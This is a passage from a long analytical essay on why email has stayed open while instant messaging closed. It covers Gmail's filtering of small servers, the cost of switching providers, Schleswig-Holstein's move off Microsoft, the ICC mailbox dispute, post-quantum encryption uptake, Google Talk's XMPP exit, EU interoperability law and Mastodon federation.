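Bill Woodcock, who heads Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, argues in *The Decline and Fall of Internet Email* (2024) that the big providers forced incompatible changes on email to keep out new entrants and weaken self-hosted servers, "mostly under the guise of" fighting spam. On this view, spam filtering is what the economic models call targeted degradation. Lopp describes almost the same outcome but attributes it to many small engineering decisions, rather than a conspiracy, by people who weren't thinking about the cost of running a server. Lopp admits to having been one of them.

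The evidence fits Lopp's account better. Google holds its own business customers to the same rules when they write to personal accounts, and the heaviest requirements apply to bulk senders, not to Alice. Judging whole networks is unfair to honest neighbours, but spammers who use residential proxies can change address within moments. Fenollosa proposes that bans apply to single addresses and start at ten minutes, but such a spammer would have moved on before the ban expired. Woodcock finds 10 to 20 genuine messages a day in the junk folder even though Packet Clearing House doesn't use outside mail providers, so misfiling evidently doesn't require a motive.

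If Google wanted to weaken competitors, it would have the most reason to mistreat mail from hosts such as Fastmail, which sell an alternative to Gmail. But the worst stories come from people whose servers have only a handful of users and pose no threat to Google, and one of the people who answered Balkan escaped the blocklists by moving the family's mail to Fastmail. This evidence is anecdotal, but it would be easy to compare the two groups systematically.

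The big providers still bear responsibility for the effect. Robert Rothenburg, who once worked for a small mail company, told Balkan that the large ones are lazy about stopping spam and have no financial incentive to filter better. Misfiled messages mostly hurt senders such as Alice. Fenollosa also proposes a daily notice to operators whose mail a provider has deleted, and a way for legitimate servers to appeal, even for a fee. Both would be hard for spammers to exploit. A provider that rejected them would be showing indifference to small servers, though not necessarily hostility.

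An individual operator whose mail is rejected can't tell whether the cause is malice, indifference or accident. In March 2026 Microsoft posted a notice that an unexplained issue might temporarily cause its servers to reject mail from some addresses at higher rates. To the owner of one of those addresses, the fault would have looked the same as a deliberate block.

A better test would send the same messages on the same schedule from matched new domains, half on small rented servers and half on Google's business service. The recipients would be new accounts at Gmail and at independent providers that gain nothing from harming small hosts. If the small servers did equally badly everywhere, spam control would be enough to explain the results. If they did badly only at Gmail, Google would need to explain the difference, although it might answer that it has better data on spam. It could also justify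 some preference for its own customers, because it can suspend them if they misbehave.

Google could learn more by using its own records to compare how often users mark mail from small and large senders as "not spam". If users who check the spam folder do this for a much larger share of the mail from small servers, the filter is harsher on those servers than accuracy requires. Evidence of intent would have to come from what Google's staff did after seeing such a result, which outsiders could learn only from internal documents.

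## What it costs to leave a provider or replace email

If Bob learns that Gmail keeps losing Alice's messages, he can leave. Kumar's argument relies on that threat, which is only as strong as Bob's willingness to switch. Inertia is supposed to protect email because SMTP is hard to replace, and that difficulty helps every provider. But inertia also keeps Bob at Gmail, which helps mainly Google.

### One address, two effects

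Bob has given bob@gmail.com to his bank, his doctor, his employer and dozens of shops. Most of them use it as his user name and send password-reset links to it. If he has 100 such accounts and needs four minutes to change each one, leaving Gmail takes almost seven hours, and he may lose access to any account he forgets to change. A competitor can offer him a better inbox but can't spare him this work, because the address belongs to Google.

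The same practice makes SMTP hard to replace. A company that wanted to replace email with its own system would have to persuade banks, shops and government offices to change their forms, their databases and the software that sends their notices. Until nearly all of them had done so, its users would still need an email address. The bank's sign-up form also accepts an address at any domain, because the bank can send a confirmation there without knowing who runs the server. A new mail host's customers can therefore use their addresses everywhere from the first day, though few Gmail users will go to the trouble of switching.

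Email may now depend more on this role than on conversation. Haverty has relatives who have an address but rarely check it, because they talk on Facebook or by text message. He notes that banks often use email only to announce that a message is waiting on their own site. Michael Grant, replying to Haverty on the same list, said the young people he had talked to opened email mainly when they expected a login code or a confirmation. When he asked them who owned email, they usually answered "google, right?" These are anecdotes, but they suggest that friends can stop using email for conversation a few at a time, without coordinating, while institutions keep requiring an address.

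Signing in to other sites with a Google account can make it harder to leave Google. When Bob clicks "Sign in with Google" on a shop's site, Google confirms who he is and sends the shop his email address and a subject ID, which stays the same even if his address changes. *Supporting Google Account username change in your app* (Reimers, Steier and Strickland, 2026) advises sites to recognise people by the subject ID. This helps users who change address within Google, but only Google can vouch for the ID, so a shop that relies on it alone can't recognise Bob after he closes his Google account. The guidance also recommends that sites offer account recovery by email and let people update their address, which would help him leave. If sites stopped letting people sign up with just an email address, Bob would still be locked in, and small mail hosts would lose the protection they get from forms that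 accept any address.

### Leaving Gmail

Suppose Bob decides to go anyway.

1. He opens an account at a new provider and gets a new address.
2. He copies his old messages. Google still lets outside programs read a Gmail mailbox through IMAP and POP, the standard protocols for fetching mail, so a mail program can copy everything across. He can also download the mailbox as a file through Takeout, Google's export service.
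3. He tells Gmail to forward new messages. This works for as long as he keeps the Google account, but Google still filters the mail first, and forwarded messages, like mailing-list posts, can fail the SPF check.
4. He changes his address at the bank, the doctor and all the rest, and tells his friends.
5. Once hardly anything arrives at the old address, he can delete the account. Mail to bob@gmail.com then fails. Google never gives a deleted address to anyone else, so no stranger can collect his password resets, but Bob can't register it again either.

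A Gmail user who leaves Google can take his messages with him but not his address. Until recently, Google told users that they usually couldn't even change a gmail.com address to another one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Google quietly began allowing the change in India in late 2025 and extended it to all users in the United States at the end of March 2026, with no date for other countries. The new address must also end in gmail.com. A user can create one new address every twelve months, up to three in total, and the old address keeps receiving mail.

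The change doesn't help someone who wants to leave, but it gives some idea of how much depends on an address. Reimers and colleagues warn that a site which identifies people by email address may fail to recognise a user who has changed it, create a duplicate account and cut the user off from existing data. This can happen even though the old address still works. Someone who closes a Gmail account loses the old address as well.

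Google is also withdrawing two features that let people use Gmail's website with an address elsewhere. Gmailify applies Gmail's spam filter and sorting to a Yahoo or Outlook mailbox, and "Check mail from other accounts" collects mail from any provider by POP. 9to5Google reported that both would end starting in January 2026. Google now gives later dates: new users lost access after the first quarter of 2026, and existing users keep it until January 2027. People can still import old mail once, have their other provider forward new mail, or read the other account in Gmail's phone app. None of this affects SMTP, but Alice's customers who read their mail on Gmail's website will have to set up forwarding, move to Gmail entirely, or read their mail somewhere else.

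There is little survey evidence on how often or why people change email providers. Gmail overtook Yahoo and Hotmail within about eight years of opening, which suggests that lock-in has limits. But many of its users may never have left their old provider. They could open a Gmail account, use it for new contacts and gradually stop using the old one, which spreads the seven hours of work over several years. Bob could move away from Gmail the same way.

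Lock-in also affects whether a cut-off would be profitable. Gmail's users can leave, but the work of switching makes them behave a little more like the contract-bound customers in the backbone model. Google would still lose advertising income if they stayed but stopped opening their inboxes.

### Moving an address at one's own domain

Alice's move is much shorter because she can keep her address by editing her MX record, so she doesn't have to give her bank a new address. Her new host copies her old messages by IMAP, and she adds its servers to her SPF record and publishes its DKIM key. She leaves the old account open for a few days, then copies over any mail that arrived there. Cohen, a historian and blogger, says one of the things email got right is that an address can be independent of any central service and "portable between providers".

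For this, she pays a yearly fee for the domain and has to deal with some unfamiliar settings. If she forgets to renew small.example, someone else can register it, receive her mail and reset her passwords, a risk Bob doesn't run. A gmail.com address may well be safer for someone who would never look at a DNS record, so it isn't surprising that most people leave the address to their provider. Organisations usually have their own domain, so the address isn't what makes leaving expensive for them.

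### Schleswig-Holstein leaves Microsoft

The government of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, moved its staff of about 30,000 from Microsoft Exchange and Outlook to the open-source programs Open-Xchange and Thunderbird. It planned to start in September 2024 and finish a year later (Schleswig-Holstein 2024, a presentation). The first accounts moved in April 2025 and the last at the beginning of October, according to heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein's e-mail systems converted to open source*. DIHK's *OpenSource am Arbeitsplatz*, a slide deck from the German chambers of commerce, lists 41,500 mailboxes, 138.7 million messages and appointments, and 2,000 incidents, or about one incident for every 21 mailboxes.

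Calendars caused the worst of the technical trouble. In Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), a letter to parliamentary committees, the digital minister Dirk Schrödter explained that the state had chosen to move every mailbox in full so that staff could carry on where they had left off. That meant moving some 14 million calendar entries, many with documents attached. The database was overloaded, and scheduling a meeting became unacceptably slow. Engineers rearranged the data over several evenings in September and postponed the move of the state police. Staff could still send and receive mail during this work because a separate component handled it. Dataport, the public agency that runs the system, had always used open-source software to exchange mail with the outside world, so it didn't have to replace that component.

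The organisational problems were harder to fix. heise online's *Open source migration* reported that Schrödter apologised to employees for the stressful weeks. Wölbert, in *Comment on the switch to open source*, supports the project but lists a serious data protection mishap, overloaded mail servers and too little consultation of staff and unions. The main difficulties in the DIHK slides include Excel macros, Access databases, heavy use of Microsoft's note-taking program, and offices that had turned their mailboxes into a business application. No email standard covers these, so they would tie an organisation to Microsoft's office software even if mail were perfectly portable.

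The ministry expects to save over €15 million a year on licences after a one-off investment of €9 million in 2026, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. At that rate, the investment would pay for itself in about seven months. But the figures come from the ministry that ordered the switch, and they also cover Windows and office programs, so the cost of moving the mail alone can't be worked out from them. The switch also took staff time. Change managers, who helped employees adapt to the new software, worked more than 16,000 hours between January and August 2025, or about half an hour per employee.

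A year after the move, 49% of state employees rated the switch as a whole positively in a study reported by ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). That is a fairly good score for a change that required employees to work overtime, though a mediocre one for new software. Neighboring Mecklenburg-Vorpommern also plans open-source systems for more than 50,000 employees, as taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026) reported in July.

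### The prosecutor's mailbox

Schleswig-Holstein chose to leave Microsoft, but Karim Khan, then prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, lost his Microsoft mailbox in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Who switched it off is still disputed.

Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, according to an Associated Press report of 15 May quoted in De Martin (2025), *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*. Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", and that it had never stopped serving the court itself. Both accounts can be true, since a provider can cut off one user and keep serving the organisation. In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, again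 denied that the company had stopped serving the court but wouldn't explain how Khan had lost access, and the court declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

In February 2026 Microsoft went further when Hugh Milward, a vice president, told British MPs that ending the service had been the court's decision, "not Microsoft's" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct this and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to a Register story summarised in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The correction removes the clearest statement that the court ended the service, which makes the staff's version more likely.

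Milward also told the MPs that if Microsoft willingly cut off customers, "we would not have a business for very long". This is Kumar's argument from the provider's side, but it covers only voluntary refusals. A company under a government order doesn't weigh lost customers against gained ones, so neither Kumar's argument nor the economic models have much bearing on a refusal the government has ordered. The United States has since extended its sanctions from individual officials to the whole court. The ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions* condemned the extension. In September 2026 Microsoft stopped working with the court because of the sanctions, according to Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026). A week later, in *US sanctions*, Anderson (2026) asked the legal scholar Benjamin Thorne how the court would manage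 without American technology.

Khan lost his mailbox, but email's openness made the loss less damaging. From a Proton account he could still write to his old contacts once he had found their addresses, though they had to learn his new one. The court is in Alice's position, since it owns its domain. As in Schleswig-Holstein, the hard part will probably be moving everything else that runs on the same supplier's software.

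### Why upgrades take so long

The inertia that keeps SMTP in place also makes it slower to improve. Mail servers usually encrypt the connections between them, but someone who records the traffic now could decrypt it later with a powerful enough quantum computer. Engineers are therefore adding ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that is designed to resist quantum attacks. The US standards institute, NIST, approved it in 2024. Most servers that support it combine it with an older method.

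*They Will See Johnny's Message* measured how far this had got by October 2026. For the million most popular domains, the study looked for the servers that handle each stage of a message's journey and tried to connect to them on three dates over four weeks. Some attempts offered only the hybrid method, so a server that accepted must support it. The study counted a domain as ready if at least one of its servers supported the method.

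| Stage | Domains | Ready on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User hands a message to own provider | 356,871 | 40.2% |
| Provider receives mail from other providers | 508,116 | 33.1% |
| User fetches mail by IMAP | 359,098 | 40.2% |
| User fetches mail by POP | 316,683 | 46.8% |
| User reads mail on a website | 65,904 | 41.0% |

Google accounts for about 87% of the ready domains in the second row. Among domains that don't use Google, only about 6% could receive mail over a hybrid connection. Microsoft's servers didn't support these connections for any domain, including nist.gov, which belongs to the institute that approved the standard. Proton's servers for incoming mail didn't support them either, although Proton sells itself on privacy.

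Both ends of a connection have to support the new hybrid method. If half of all senders and half of all receivers upgraded independently, only a quarter of messages would benefit. To test the sending side, the researchers sent mail to their own server from accounts at eight providers. Only Migadu and Namecheap used the hybrid method. Google, Yahoo and Mailgun accept it for incoming mail but didn't offer it for outgoing mail. Eight providers are a small sample, but the three that support only one direction show that counting the servers that accept the hybrid method overstates how much mail is protected.

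The researchers then configured their server to reject the old key exchange. Of the six providers that couldn't use the new one, Google and Proton held the message back. Yahoo, Outlook, Zoho and Mailgun sent it unencrypted, so the stricter setting left the message readable to anyone who intercepted it. Exim and Postfix, the programs behind 94% of mail servers in a 2025 survey, did the same when built without ML-KEM. Encryption was a late addition to SMTP, and a sender that can't agree on it usually falls back to plain text so that the message still arrives. This fallback lets very old servers stay on the network, but it also prevents a receiver from safely requiring stronger encryption until it refuses unencrypted mail too.

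Standards for requiring encryption exist, but few domains use them. The paper cites a scan of 1.76 million domains in which roughly 220 (0.0124%) had activated one of them, MTA-STS.

Upgrades go faster when fewer parties have to agree. On webmail sites, support rose from 36.2% to 41.0% in two weeks, mostly because independent hosting servers running the control panel cPanel enabled it. Webmail sites connect to a browser, so no other mail provider has to do anything. Support for receiving mail from other providers rose by 0.2 percentage points over the whole four weeks, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

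A provider as large as Google could speed up the adoption of hybrid encryption by requiring it for delivery, much as it did with authentication in 2024. It would have to start with its own outgoing servers. Most small hosts would need new software to keep reaching Gmail users, and Alice would again depend on a deadline that Google sets.

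## Why instant messaging lost the openness that email kept

Instant messaging does much the same job as email, and for some years it had an open protocol that worked in a similar way. Google adopted that protocol in 2006 and let its chat users write to people on other companies' servers, then withdrew in stages from 2013 while keeping Gmail open. Since Google made both decisions, chat is a useful test of Kumar's argument, though only a single case.

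### AOL keeps Microsoft out

Chat had a dominant provider before it had an open standard. *Open IM-ing inevitable* (Schultz, 1999) reported that AOL Instant Messenger had 40 million registered users who sent more than 430 million messages a day. On 22 July 1999, Microsoft released MSN Messenger, whose users could also write to AOL's. Microsoft had no agreement with AOL, and AOL blocked the messages. According to CBS News' *AOL, Microsoft Square Off*, Microsoft released new versions that got around the block, and AOL blocked those too. AOL called this trespassing, while Microsoft argued that instant messages should flow freely between services, as email does.

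A week after the launch, Microsoft, Yahoo, AT&T and five other companies sent AOL's chief executive an open letter asking AOL to help develop an open standard (Microsoft, *Computer Industry Representatives Call on AOL to Join in Advancing Instant Messaging*, 1999). AOL held out. Internet News' *Microsoft Concedes to AOL in Messaging War* (1999) reported that Microsoft removed the feature in November, citing security concerns. AOL's customers had little reason to protest losing a connection that had existed for only a few days. Experts told Schultz that messaging would probably become as open as email anyway.

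American regulators stepped in when AOL merged with Time Warner, which owned cable networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the merger in January 2001 on a condition that the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) reprints. The merged company could not offer new chat features such as streaming video over its own broadband lines until it did one of three things:

1. connect its servers to other companies' under a standard from the IETF or a similar body;
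2. sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor, and with two more within 180 days;
3. show that circumstances had changed enough to make the condition unnecessary.

The merger condition let AOL keep its existing text service closed. It covered only future generations of the service, according to *Network effects and merger analysis* by Faulhaber, who had advised the FCC on the merger. A coalition of AOL's rivals was sceptical of the decision, according to Computerworld's *Competitors say instant messaging decision little help*.

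AOL took the third way out. It showed that its share of chat users had fallen from 100% in June 1999, when it owned the only two significant services, to 58.5% in February 2003. The FCC lifted the condition that July. But AOL's share had already fallen to 61.5% by December 2000, just before the FCC imposed the condition, so only three points of the fall came after that. Two commissioners dissented from the 2003 decision on similar grounds, calling the erosion slight.

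So AOL never had to open its network, though keeping it closed didn't preserve its lead. It was easier for users to open an account on another service than to get AOL to connect to it. A survey cited in the proceedings found that 20% of AOL's users also used another chat service, and a program called Trillian could sign in to AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo at once. A second account was free and took a few minutes to set up, which probably explains why nobody pressed AOL as hard as the aerospace firms had pressed the mail companies in 1988.

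Microsoft and Yahoo both signed the 1999 letter, but four years later they still hadn't connected their messaging services to each other. They seem to have wanted openness mainly to reach AOL's users.

### How XMPP carries a message

In 1999 a group of developers started Jabber, an open protocol for chat. The IETF standardised it in 2004 as the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol, or XMPP ("presence" means information about who is online). Its addresses look like email addresses. Suppose that in 2006 Alice's hosting company also runs a chat server for small.example, and Bob chats from bob@gmail.com.

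1. Alice's chat program sends her message to her host's server.
2. The server takes gmail.com from Bob's address, finds Google's chat server through the domain name system and connects to it.
3. Google's server checks that the connection really comes from small.example. It does this by "dial-back", which means contacting the server responsible for that domain and asking it to confirm.
4. Alice's server hands over the message, and Google displays it in Bob's chat window. If Bob has accepted Alice as a contact, Google also tells her server when he is online.

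Google launched its chat service, Google Talk, in 2005 and connected it to other servers on 17 January 2006. Neowin's *Google Talk activates XMPP server-to-server communications* explained to readers that this worked like email, with a different protocol. Jazayeri (2006), in *Open federation for Google Talk*, hoped that it would help make chat as ubiquitous as email. In an accompanying page for developers, Google (2006) promised that other providers could connect without approval or paperwork. The page named six partners, including the internet providers Earthlink and Tiscali, and mentioned thousands of smaller ones. Tech Monitor pointed out that the three biggest chat networks, AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft, were not on the list. Yahoo and Microsoft were about to connect to each other under a private deal that excluded everyone else.

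### How Google closed Talk

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2006 | Google Talk begins exchanging messages with other XMPP servers |
| May 2013 | Google introduces Hangouts, which can't do this, as Talk's replacement |
| May 2014 | jabber.org and other independent servers refuse Google's unencrypted connections |
| February 2015 | Google retires its Talk program for Windows |
| 26 June 2017 | Google stops exchanging messages with other servers |
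| 16 June 2022 | Google stops supporting other developers' chat programs |

Google gave several reasons for using proprietary technology in Hangouts. In *Google defends its use of proprietary tech in Hangouts* (2013), a PCWorld article, a spokeswoman said that "no company has been willing to join our efforts" in seven years. She added that openness had exposed users to spam, and that the standard, which predated smartphones, took no account of a phone's limited battery and bandwidth and didn't define audio and video well. According to No Jitter, Chee Chew, who spoke for Google on Hangouts, said the company hadn't seen "significant uptake" of connections between servers and that most of the uptake came from spammers. That same week Larry Page, Google's chief executive, complained that Microsoft had connected Outlook.com to Google Talk without offering Google anything similar in return.

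The digital rights group EFF criticised Google's move at the time. It argued that connections between services reduce lock-in and make providers compete on quality and privacy, and that Google could have published the Hangouts protocol despite its new technical needs. It also noted that Google didn't warn its users, who just saw their friends on other servers stop appearing as available.

Later the fault was even harder to see. According to fippo (2015), in *No, it's not the end of XMPP for Google Talk*, a post on the XMPP foundation's site, outside contacts appeared online in Hangouts but their messages got lost. A sender would probably have concluded that the recipient was ignoring her. As with mail that Gmail misfiles, neither could easily tell that the provider was to blame.

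Some server operators also cut off Google. The 2004 standard required servers to support encrypted connections to each other, and Google never added this to Talk. In May 2014 jabber.org, one of the oldest public servers, began refusing unencrypted connections, so its users could no longer exchange messages with Google's users. Email servers would usually have delivered the messages unencrypted.

### Few people to lose

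Kumar blames boxed platforms for the loss of openness. On these platforms, one company supplies both the program and the server, and users rarely write to outsiders. Kumar's examples are Google Talk, AOL Instant Messenger, Facebook Chat and Skype, which all supported the open XMPP protocol at some point between 2005 and 2014 and later moved their users to closed protocols.

That list mixes two kinds of openness, the freedom to choose a chat program and the ability to write to people on other services. The XMPP Standards Foundation's *Detailed technical briefing* (2025) describes Facebook's support, announced in 2008, as an interface through which people could use other chat programs with their Facebook accounts. When Facebook removed it in 2015, its users lost that choice of program but kept all their contacts, since the interface had never let them write to people on other services. Google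 Talk is a better test because its users could write to people on other services.

Nobody seems to have published a count of messages between Google Talk and other servers. Google had the records but offered only Chew's remark. Mike Hearn, who worked at Google at the time, was blunter in a Hacker News comment from about 2016 (as mike_hearn), writing that "Nobody used federation" except spammers, who used it a lot. Both accounts come from the company that closed the connection. One person who replied to Hearn remembered an office where some colleagues ran their own XMPP servers and could all reach each other through Google, but admitted that this might be a "nerd specific environment".

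Their claim is plausible even without a count, because the people Google Talk users were most likely to know on other services were on AOL, Yahoo or Microsoft, which they couldn't reach through XMPP. In contrast, nearly everything that arrives in Gmail comes from other providers. The economic models imply that a network loses little by closing if its users have few outside contacts. Google's treatment of spam also supports this reading. When spam made up most of all email, Google paid to filter it because the rest included mail its users needed. Google dropped the chat connection when spam became a problem there, since its users had far fewer outside messages to lose.

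The other half of Kumar's explanation, that one company supplied both the program and the server, matters less. In 2006 Google invited people to use any XMPP program with Talk. In 2017 it ended the connection to other servers but let those programs keep working for one-to-one chats (*Updates in G Suite to streamline Hangouts and Gmail*), and according to a later Google notice they did so until June 2022. These independent programs did not preserve the connection, because it ran between servers. Kumar advises people to choose programs and servers made by different groups, but only the choice of server would have helped here.

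Kumar also takes the lack of outside contacts as given, but it needs explaining. In October 2002, two years before the IETF published XMPP, AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo had about 86 million monthly chat users between them (counting anyone on two services twice). Joining a shared network after that would have given each company's rivals access to its existing users. The email networks merged while most people had no address, so there was hardly any audience to protect.

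### How much Google's exit hurt XMPP

John Levine wrote in 2025 that XMPP was a federated service for a while, until a provider "named after a large number" (Google) made incompatible changes and the network fell apart.

This overstates Google's role. Jazayeri said in 2006 that Talk users could reach "millions" of people on other services, a small number compared with the 86 million on the closed networks a few years earlier. Most people who used chat had never been on XMPP, so Google's departure can't explain their absence.

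For the people who did use it, though, the loss was probably large. Someone at jabber.org in 2013 may well have had more friends at gmail.com than at any other server. That person had to open a Google account or stop chatting with them, which is the choice EFF warned about. There seems to be no count of users on independent servers before and after Google's withdrawal. Even with one, it would be hard to tell how many people left because of the withdrawal, since WhatsApp was growing over the same years.

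The XMPP network survived. Peter Saint-Andre, who then ran the XMPP foundation, said in 2013 that Google could stop supporting the protocol but couldn't kill it. *Jabber/XMPP*, an essay by one of its developers on the protocol's first 25 years, says that some people now working on XMPP are younger than the protocol. Anyone can still start an XMPP server and exchange messages with the others. A new XMPP server can join its network more easily than a new email server can, but its users can reach far fewer people.

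### Features and phones

Google and Hearn both argued that XMPP couldn't keep up. Hearn wrote that it worked badly on phones and in web browsers, that Google's own programs had already stopped using it, and that features that didn't fit the protocol were harder to build.

XMPP's developers concede part of this. The protocol changes through extensions, which anyone can propose and each program's developers must then adopt. *Jabber/XMPP* gives two examples of slow adoption, from the years in which WhatsApp won its users. The extension that stops messages getting lost when a phone's connection drops was stable in 2009, two years after the first iPhone, but most software didn't have it until 2014 or 2015. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the two people in a conversation read it, began to spread among XMPP programs in 2016.

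WhatsApp is the best evidence that XMPP's difficulty on phones lay in coordinating changes across an open network. According to the XMPP foundation, WhatsApp began as an XMPP service that permitted only one program, and its engineers later converted the protocol's wordy text format into a compact binary one. So XMPP could run well on phones when one company controlled both ends and could change them together. A network of independent servers and programs has to wait for each author to catch up. Educated Guesswork's *End-to-End Encryption and Messaging Interoperability* likewise notes that the operator of a closed service can update everybody's program at about the same time and eventually refuse the old versions.

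Matrix, a newer open chat protocol, did develop quickly, but not all of its programs kept up. In 2021 Kumar found that Matrix was gaining new features every month and that only Element, made by the company behind most of Matrix's software, supported all of them. Users of other programs sometimes had to open Element. Kumar thought this brought Matrix close to being a boxed platform, even though anyone could run a server.

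Slow standards still don't explain why Google dropped the connection for plain text, which worked. It could have kept Hangouts' video calls and stickers for its own users and passed ordinary messages to other servers, much as gateways once carried mail between X.400 and the internet. The software to translate between XMPP and Hangouts already existed, at least in part. *Did Google REALLY Kill Off All XMPP/Jabber Support In Google+ Hangouts?* (Disruptive Telephony, 2013) describes a message sent over XMPP from Apple's chat program in May 2013 that reached a friend in Hangouts. Google kept that translation going for another nine years and dropped only the link to other servers. Spam and low use explain that choice better than slow standards do, although slow standards help explain why XMPP later lost so many users to WhatsApp.

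Email's standards change even more slowly, but it has kept its users. They expect little from it beyond delivering text and attachments to any address, and no newer service can do that for a bank or a government office.

### Addresses and phone numbers

Email and XMPP addresses include the provider's domain. WhatsApp and many of its competitors identify people by phone number, which doesn't show what chat service the owner uses.

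Phone companies had a similar problem once customers could take their numbers with them. In North America, the first digits after the area code used to identify a particular switch, and so a carrier. Carriers now use a shared database to look up who serves each number. Chat would need something more complicated, because only one carrier serves each number but several chat services can use it. If Bob is on both WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage, +1 415 555 1111 is his address on each.

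Educated Guesswork suggests having the messaging program add the service's name to the phone number. Alice would pick "WhatsApp" from a menu, and her program would turn Bob's number into an address at whatsapp.com. The menu works with a handful of services but would be unusable with hundreds. The alternative is a shared directory of the services each number uses, but somebody would have to run it and decide who may search it.

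Hearn thinks phone numbers make connections between services unnecessary. Nearly everyone has a list of their contacts' numbers, any new app can ask to read it, and many countries let customers keep their number when they change carriers. Gmail users can't take a gmail.com address to another provider. People can also run several chat apps on one phone and see all the notifications in one place, so they lose little by having them all. Hearn credits the phone number with much of WhatsApp's growth to hundreds of millions of users with only 50 employees, since phone shops helped people who had lost access to their accounts.

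This is a good argument about leaving a service but a weaker one about joining a new one. A new chat app can find out which of Alice's contacts have installed it, but on the first day hardly any have, whereas the first customer of a new mail host can already write to several billion people. Others on Hacker News made the same objection to Hearn, that you still have to use the same app as the person you want to chat with. Hearn also expected a closed network to finish off email, but about ten years later email is still open.

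### A legal duty to connect

The EU has tried to get the effect of a shared protocol by law. Its Digital Markets Act, which does not cover Gmail, requires the largest messaging services to connect with competitors that ask, but doesn't require competitors to ask. So far this requirement applies only to Meta, for WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. Meta had to start with text messages and files between two people. Group chats were due two years after the Commission designated the service, and calls are due after four.

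The Commission designated both services in September 2023, and Meta announced the first two connections to WhatsApp in November 2025, with the little-known apps BirdyChat and Haiket. The connections work only in Europe, and only for users who switch them on. The better-known apps Signal and Threema had already ruled out connecting to WhatsApp because they thought it would weaken their users' privacy. In the economic models, the operator of a small network always wants the best possible link to the large one, but the models leave out the possibility that the small network attracts users by being different.

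The XMPP foundation objects to how Meta went about it:

- Companies have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the detailed documents, which shuts out non-profits and open-source developers.
- Meta offers an interface that it controls and can change, where the foundation wants a protocol that nobody owns.
- Outside users seem to need an identity within Meta's system, so Meta could track people who have never signed up with it.
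- A service that wants to reach ten others through such interfaces has to build and maintain ten separate bridges. Two large companies could each publish an interface, decline to use the other's, and both call themselves open.

The foundation wants Meta to adopt XMPP, so it isn't a neutral judge. Its last point is the strongest, and the law makes the problem worse. Because the duty applies only to gatekeepers, BirdyChat and Haiket can each reach WhatsApp but not each other. By contrast, when the commercial mail services joined the internet, each eventually gained a route to all the others.

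Meta argues that connecting servers directly, as email does, would expose its users to spam and abuse. The foundation answers that a provider can separate outside traffic from its own users' messages, block badly run domains and, in an emergency, block all outside traffic. Email providers already do most of this, though it somewhat disadvantages small hosts like Alice's.

Some of the delay has technical causes. Both services have to use compatible encryption, or else something between them has to decrypt each message. Email mostly avoids this problem because most of it isn't encrypted end to end. Educated Guesswork called the law's three-month deadline for basic messaging fairly implausible, because a standard for encrypted group chat had taken about four years to write. It also pointed out that Facebook had spent years trying to connect Messenger to WhatsApp, both of which it owned.

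Lawmakers have considered a similar duty for social networks. The Digital Markets Act told the Commission to assess, in a review due by May 2026, whether to extend the messaging rules to them. In the United States, a House committee approved a bill in 2021 that would have made the largest platforms connect with competitors, but the full House never voted on it. A Utah law passed in 2025 and due to take effect in July 2026 requires social media companies to let users share their data with other services through open protocols. *On The Web, The Best Outcome Is Email*, a blog post from the months when people were leaving Twitter for Mastodon, argues that email and the web never needed such laws because their designers made them open from the start. The post is skeptical that social media can become open without one.

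Meta has sometimes opened up without a law requiring it. The XMPP foundation points out that the company supports an open protocol on Threads, where it was trying to catch up with Twitter and Bluesky, but resists one on WhatsApp, where it leads. Similarly, Google opened Google Talk when the service was a newcomer, and AOL was far ahead when it kept Microsoft out.

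## Mastodon and Threads compared with email

Threads was new when Meta began connecting it to outside servers, and it now has 500 million monthly users. Most of the people it can connect to use Mastodon, free software for publishing short posts. Mastodon is federated like email, and its servers exchange posts through ActivityPub, an open protocol that the World Wide Web Consortium recommends. Other programs, such as Pixelfed for photos and PeerTube for video, also use ActivityPub, and together with Mastodon they form a network called the fediverse.

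### The path of one post

Suppose Alice's hosting company also runs a Mastodon server, where she has the account @alice@small.example. Bob has an account on mastodon.social, the largest server, and wants to read her posts.

1. Bob types her address into the search box. His server takes the domain from it and asks the server at small.example for Alice's profile, which gives the web address of her inbox.
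2. Bob clicks "follow", and his server sends a request to that inbox. Alice's server accepts it and adds Bob to her list of followers.
3. Alice writes a post. Her server stores it in her outbox as structured text, with the author, the time, the content and the intended audience each in a labelled field.
4. Her server works out which servers her followers use and sends a signed copy to each. If 300 of them are on mastodon.social, one copy normally serves them all.
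5. mastodon.social checks the signature against a key that Alice's server publishes, and checks that its own moderators haven't blocked small.example. It then stores the post and shows it in Bob's timeline.
6. If Bob replies, his server delivers the reply to Alice's inbox in the same way.

Xavier (2024), in *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises*, calls the way Fediverse servers exchange messages "JSON over email", after the text format they use. In both systems, the domain in an address tells other servers where to deliver messages, and a host can join without anyone's permission.

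But Alice's account works more like a mailing list than ordinary email, because Bob subscribed to her instead of being picked as a recipient. Her server sends her posts only to servers where somebody follows her. If nobody on a 50-user server follows her, those users are unlikely to find her posts through search or in discussions. A tiny mail host receives everything sent to its customers, just as Gmail does, but an account on a tiny Mastodon server shows much less of the network than one on mastodon.social. In the backbone model's terms, the link between servers is good for people who already follow each other and poor for everyone else.

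Most posts are also public. If the connection between the two servers broke, Bob could still read Alice's posts on her server's website without an account, though he couldn't reply. He has no such way to read an email that Gmail refused.

### Blocking whole servers

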